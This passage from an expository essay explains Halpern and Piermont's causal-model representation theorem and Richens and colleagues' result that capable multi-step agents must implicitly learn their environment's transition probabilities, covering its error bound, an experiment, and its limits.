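The driver's habit illustrates cancellation. One list contains the habit and its opposite, which is to take the direct road when it is wet and the detour when it is dry. The other list contains "always detour" and "always direct". Whether it is wet or dry, each list has one policy that takes the detour and one that takes the direct road. So if she prefers the habit to "always detour", she must like "always direct" at least as much as the opposite of the habit. The average payoffs fit this, since the habit averages 9.4 against 8 for "always detour", and "always direct" averages 8.2 against 6.8 for the opposite of the habit.

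Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks plans by their expected utility under some acyclic causal model, with some probabilities for the background and some utilities for the outcomes. More than one such model may fit the ranking. For example, the detour is worth 8 whether the road is wet or dry, so we can't tell from the ranking which she expects if she takes it. If the ranking instead determines exactly one value for every variable after every intervention, all the models that fit it give the same counterfactuals, at least for the background states she considers possible.

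The theorem shows that a chooser with sufficiently orderly preferences behaves as if she used a causal model. It doesn't show that the model is correct, and Bob in his Italian hotel could satisfy all five axioms. Halpern and Piermont take the boundary between the agent and the world as given, because the variables and possible interventions are fixed before she ranks anything. She even has to rank interventions she can't carry out, such as drying the road. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she could prefer do(F=C) to do(F=D) and also do(A=D) to do(A=C), and a single causal model would fit both preferences. The theorem doesn't determine which preference should guide her.

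### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must have learned about its actual environment. The environment has finitely many states, and an action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

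We give the agent goals made up of subgoals that it must achieve in order, possibly with alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine by a series of steps, or else find an engineer and alert her. For every goal with at most n subgoals in a sequence, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act on each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

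|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error is at most 0.1 for a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals. This bound rises to about 0.14 if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, and falls to 0.01 if a perfect agent can handle 5,001 subgoals. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a probability of 0.001 and 51 subgoals, it is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent may know very little about such events.

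The method relies on goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. We ask the agent to press the button 50 times, and its first move must commit it to either the light coming on at most k times or the light coming on more than k times. It succeeds if the alternative it chose occurs, so a good agent picks the more probable one. If its choice switches when k is about 15, the light must come on about 30% of the time.

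Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more capable. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was now the largest number of subgoals at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

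The theorem only partly counts against Brooks. An agent this capable must have learned the equivalent of a model, even if it has no explicit one, but it need not use that information to plan. The result also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, even a perfect policy provides no information about the size of the probabilities. Choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill is a one-step decision, so an agent can get it right without such a model.

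Representation theorems such as Halpern and Piermont's recover what an agent appears to believe, but Richens and colleagues point out that these beliefs may have nothing to do with the environment. We may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues' method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, including those for actions the agent wouldn't take in pursuit of its present goal. This is possible because the agent would take those actions if it had other goals, so an agent with a single fixed goal doesn't give us evidence about them.

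The recovered probabilities may also fall short of a full causal model. If a state consists of two variables, the probabilities usually don't determine which one influences the other within a time step. An agent doesn't need to know this to pursue new goals, but an earlier theorem by two of the same researchers implies that it does to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in the environment.

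Richens and colleagues take the boundary as given too. Their agent is a function from histories and goals to actions, and their environment responds only to the current state and action. A predictor that reads the agent's code doesn't fit this description, because its response depends on what the program would do in other situations. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes the accident Holtman wanted to prevent, since a machine that has wrecked its own core can't act to restore it.
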